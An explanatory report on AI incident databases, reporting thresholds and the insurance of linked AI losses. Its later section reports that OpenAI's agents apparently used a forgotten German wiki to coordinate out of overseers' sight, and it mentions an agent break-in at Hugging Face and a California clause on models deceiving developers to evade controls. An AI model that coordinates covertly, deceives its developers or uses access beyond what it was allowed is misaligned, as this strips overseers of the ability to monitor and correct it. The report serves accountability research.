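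The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, which had about six times as many incidents as the volunteers' database. The software groups articles only within a four-day window, so an article that appears a week after an event can become a second entry.

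The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository accepts submissions from the public. It defines an incident, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, as a "sudden" event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm. The definition therefore includes some events that the OECD would call hazards, but harms that build up over years fit it poorly.

Both of the larger collections are growing fast. According to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. Before 2022 it recorded fewer than 100 a year. The OECD monitor counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

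Much of the gap can come from method. Mengesha and colleagues also searched the OECD monitor for harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, three individual cases remained.

The totals for past years also keep changing, because editors add old events late. In September 2026 the newest entries in the AI Incident Database included a Kansas police officer's arrest in October 2022 and a knife attack in Zürich in October 2024. Of the five entries on its front page at the time, four concerned people who had deliberately misused a system, for example to track a former partner with a licence-plate reader. Only one concerned an error by an AI system, a program for writing up medical appointments that had falsely noted that an Australian patient took psychedelic mushrooms.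 That entry covers one patient, whether or not the program made similar mistakes in other people's records.

Research based on these collections has the same gaps. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combines 9,705 entries from all three to study how organisations respond to incidents, but represents each entry by a single media article. If that article appeared early, the outcome is missing. An entry based on the first reports about PocketOS, for example, would omit the company's later recovery of its database. Popchanovska and colleagues also warn that a response announced in the press may never have happened.

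### Why a count is not a rate

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database.

The 55% increase in recorded harms from 2024 to 2025 could come from more use of AI, more harm per use, or a larger share of harms being recorded. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and the recorded share stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 22%. If use grew by 20% and greater interest from journalists raised the recorded share by 29%, harm per use did not change.

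Surveys of companies don't depend on news coverage, but staff can report only the incidents they noticed. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders in many countries, but not in China, about AI incidents in their organisations. The share reporting any incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but within that group, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that the problems grew mostly at organisations that already had them, perhaps because those organisations used AI more, though the survey cannot confirm this.

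### Six filters between an event and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system and make a record that survives. The record must reach a person who discloses it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fall within the database's scope.

| Filter | A man ranked as least urgent dies of a torn aorta | The tool ranks 100 heart-attack patients too low over a year |
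|---|---|---|
| Detection | Staff find him dead in the waiting room | Each case looks like an ordinary misjudgement |
| Attribution | His place in the queue came from the tool | Staff blame vague symptoms or a busy night |
| Recording | The death leads to an inquiry | Each patient's file mentions only that patient |
| Disclosure | His family talks to a reporter | Nobody knows there is a pattern to disclose |
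| Capture | Several newspapers cover the death | A medical journal may publish a study years later |
| Scope | One event with a clear harm | Editors may see a general problem and no specific event |

An event must pass all six filters, so modest differences at each one multiply. If every filter let through 90% of sudden deaths, 53% would reach the database. If every filter let through half of the slow failures, only 1.6% would reach it. Even if the two kinds of failure were equally common in hospitals, the database would contain 34 sudden deaths for each slow failure.

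Many events are never recorded because nobody detects them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Engineers were watching those services all day, whereas a person wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event is most likely to be recorded if it is sudden, dramatic and clearly caused by AI, and if the victim is an individual who speaks English and has the means to complain. As an example of harm that goes unrecorded, they describe a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English. The model penalises people from certain postcodes for years, no reporter investigates, and the lender eventually replaces it.

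Even a slow failure that does reach a database usually becomes one entry. Robodebt wrongly charged hundreds of thousands of people, but as a single entry it would count the same as one misidentified suspect. Comparing the number of entries would therefore underestimate repeated errors relative to severe single ones, because most repeated errors are missing and each recorded failure counts once, however many people it affected. Common-cause failures that stop a service, such as Waymo's in the San Francisco blackout, are easy to detect, so they are underestimated mainly because each counts once.

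*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a large study of incidents involving children, has the same limits. It classified 1,331 incidents in which AI had harmed a child or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Each had to be a discrete event or episode with enough public detail to classify, which excludes much of the harm that builds up slowly. One case was the kind of event that passes all six filters within hours. A weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student.

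Jiao and colleagues tried to capture wider effects by giving each incident two codes, one for harm to an individual child and one for harm to a population. For the Baltimore case, the codes were loss of rights and erosion of due process. They found that the two kinds of harm often occurred together, but this is partly because the coders were supposed to assign one code of each kind to every incident. The population code also covers only the type of harm, so it can't be used to tell how many students the detector had flagged.

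More usefully, the study found that harm occurred most often alongside misuse, poor governance and unsuitable deployment, and less often alongside defects in the model. This agrees with the accident investigations. But the two coders' agreement on these causes was only 0.67, where 1 is perfect, so Jiao and colleagues treat the result as provisional.

### Setting incidents against use

To turn a count of incidents into a rate, researchers need to know how many times harm could have occurred. For driverless cars, miles driven is a good measure of this. American regulators require crash reports and some operators publish their cars' mileage, so anyone can calculate crashes per mile for those operators. For most other AI systems, nobody outside the company knows how often people use them.

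Mengesha and colleagues estimated a denominator for the chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. They first estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied this share to all chatbots. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate that 60% of the answers were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

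| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful answer | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful answer | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |

Judging by the databases, the danger appears to have grown six- to tenfold. The researchers estimate that the number of harmful answers grew by two-thirds, while the risk in any one conversation fell by 44%. A chatbot company could therefore truthfully say that its product had become safer, even though more people were getting harmful answers.

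The figures in the table, given in millions, are rough estimates. OpenAI measured bad answers on deliberately difficult conversations, so the shares of bad answers are probably too high for ordinary conversations, and other companies' chatbots may behave differently. The direction of change is more reliable than the figures themselves, but it is not certain. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the others, the probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen was only 59%.

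Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, attempt something similar for the most advanced AI as a whole. They build one index of incidents and another of usage, each from several data series, and plot the ratio between them. To check the result, they leave out one or two series at a time and see how much the ratio changes. This protects against a single odd series, but not against a bias that all of them share. If every incident series depends on the news, for example, they will all rise when reporters become more interested in AI, and leaving one out will change little. The usage index can also count a thousand requests to fix spelling the same as a thousand requests to move money. Trout and colleagues discuss biases in both indices and doubts about whether they measure what they are meant to.

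### Why insurers fear linked losses

Insurers need to know how often failures occur because they have to set prices before the losses happen. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers are not pricing this risk for AI agents. Most of it falls under "silent coverage", meaning older policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers may have to pay for an agent's error without having charged for that risk or knowing how many such errors they have covered.

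They also describe the worst incidents as becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. This is weak evidence that agents are more dangerous per use, because the worst case so far tends to become more severe as more people use a technology, even if the risk per use stays the same.

Whether losses happen together matters more to an insurer than the size of any one loss. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year that its agent causes a loss of $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $10 million, and will almost never have more than 130. If all the companies use one model that fails everywhere at once in one year out of 100, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but in the bad year the insurer owes $1 billion, 100 times the average.

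An insurer can plan for one enormous loss more easily than for many small ones at once, because each policy has a limit. If the insurer has promised each company at most $50 million, no single error can cost it more than that. The limit doesn't help when 10,000 companies make small claims in the same week. Home insurers avoid this problem by spreading their policies over many regions, so that one storm can't hit them all. Insurers of AI agents can't spread their risk as widely, because three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. They consider the risk of such a provider failing uninsurable at present, so they recommend that insurers exclude the losses it would cause.

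Insurers also have to decide what counts as one incident. Suppose the vendor of the triage tool has a policy that pays up to $5 million per event, and its faulty update costs each of sixty hospitals $500,000. The insurer pays $5 million if the contract treats the update as one event, but $30 million if each hospital counts as a separate event and the policy has no yearly limit. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider specifying in the contract what makes many losses count as one event.

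Past claims are a poor guide to the price of insurance because AI agents are improving quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. They want insurers to pool their incident records and to use performance tests as well as past losses. The lead author works for a company in the AI insurance business, and insurers and brokers contributed to the report, so some of the people making its case for more insurance stand to gain from it, though this doesn't change how linked losses add up.

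### What the law requires

Reporting laws set a threshold of harm, and a company has to report only what lies above it.

| Rule | Who reports | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies responsible for high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| EU code of practice | General-purpose model developers that have signed it | Serious security breaches and serious harm | 5 days for a breach, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
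| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | The same as in California | 72 hours |

The details of the AI Act and the California law come from Sidhu and colleagues, and the New York deadline comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The code's deadlines come from The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

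The AI Act's definition of a serious incident largely follows the OECD's. It covers deaths, other serious harm and any breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A single death qualifies, but thousands of small financial losses may not, unless they also involve a breach of someone's rights. The Act does take some account of scale, because its two-day reporting deadline also applies to a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, until December 2027, so the Act may produce little information about these systems before then.

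California's definition is narrower. It covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so small harms that add up over a year don't qualify as catastrophic. Under this definition, Anthropic would not have had to report its misrouted requests, however many users got worse answers.

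New York's legislature first chose a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, then adopted California's definition. In both laws, the deception clause is unusual because it can require a report before anyone is harmed.

These reports will add little to the public databases. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither American law requires public disclosure, and that reports under the AI Act go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. In May 2026 Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of AI systems in use worldwide were not covered by any reporting scheme.

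### An event below the threshold

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the site's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as improvised message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

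OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Reuters also reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as a case of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, similar to cases it had already described in its research. It had handled the July break-in at Hugging Face, another company, as a security incident.

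That distinction is reasonable as far as the rules go. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, but The Next Web notes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts qualifies as neither a serious security breach nor serious harm. California's deception clause comes closest to applying, but it requires evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased a catastrophic risk.

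The behaviour was still worth knowing about. Nolan describes the events as closely parallel to those that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In the British AI Security Institute's July test, agents also reused material that an earlier agent had left online. If a laboratory had known that agents could coordinate through forgotten websites, it might have restricted their internet access sooner, but nobody can say whether an earlier report would have prevented either event.

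The episode passed the six filters mostly by luck, because the wiki kept a history of deleted pages and outsiders read it. It is hard to count in the OECD monitor because the AI-generated entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines it with the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI treats as a separate event. The monitor's software also often splits one event into several entries.

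On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how it will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour. It also released six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. The framework covers events that the law leaves out. But it is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases meet its standard, so readers can't tell whether the six reports cover most of what happened or a small part of it.

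### The case for recording minor events

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System is designed to collect reports of minor events, which pilots, mechanics and flight attendants submit confidentially. It had received more than a million reports by the time Turri and Dzombak (2022) compared it with AI incident databases. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used equivalent for near misses in AI.

Minor events give earlier warning because there are more of them. Suppose a fault in the triage tool occurs 200 times a year across all hospitals and kills the patient in one of every 200 cases. On average, a year passes before the first death. If nurses reported the harmless cases, the vendor would have ten reports after about 18 days.

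Reports of minor events help prevent serious ones only if both have the same cause. In most of the earlier crashes of Uber's test cars, another vehicle hit the test car, so those crashes revealed little about how the software handled pedestrians. The operators' routine encounters with jaywalkers would have been more informative. Reports therefore need to describe what the system did as well as how much damage followed.

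Collecting more reports also brings in more useless ones. For example, the OECD monitor includes *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry about a company reorganisation that had not itself harmed anyone. An agency that received 100,000 reports a year and spent half an hour sorting each would need about 30 full-time staff. If one report in 1,000 revealed a serious fault, each discovery would take 500 hours of work. That much work may be worthwhile to find faults that kill people, but not to find spelling mistakes.

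Individual reports are unsuitable for very common errors, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users gives more wrong answers in a day than anyone could report. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are widespread or too private for people to report. Individual reports suit rarer events in which the details matter, such as an agent using a password it was never meant to have.

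Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warns that reporting could lead to litigation, which would make a reporting law hard to pass. Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society, a nonprofit, replies that taking part lowers the legal risk, because a company that learned from reported incidents can prove that it acted reasonably. Both can be right, since a report helps a company that fixed the problem but hurts one that did nothing. Companies that ignored their problems would then have the strongest reason not to report them.

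Aviation deals with this fear by keeping reports confidential, and Trout and colleagues propose a similar voluntary, anonymised database for AI, run by the American standards agency NIST. But outsiders can't check confidential reports or hold a company to account for them, so Trout and colleagues would make disclosure mandatory for severe incidents. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* also combines mandatory and voluntary reports, and adds a channel for the public. The public channel matters most for repeated errors, because the people affected may notice a pattern that the company has missed or doesn't want to report.
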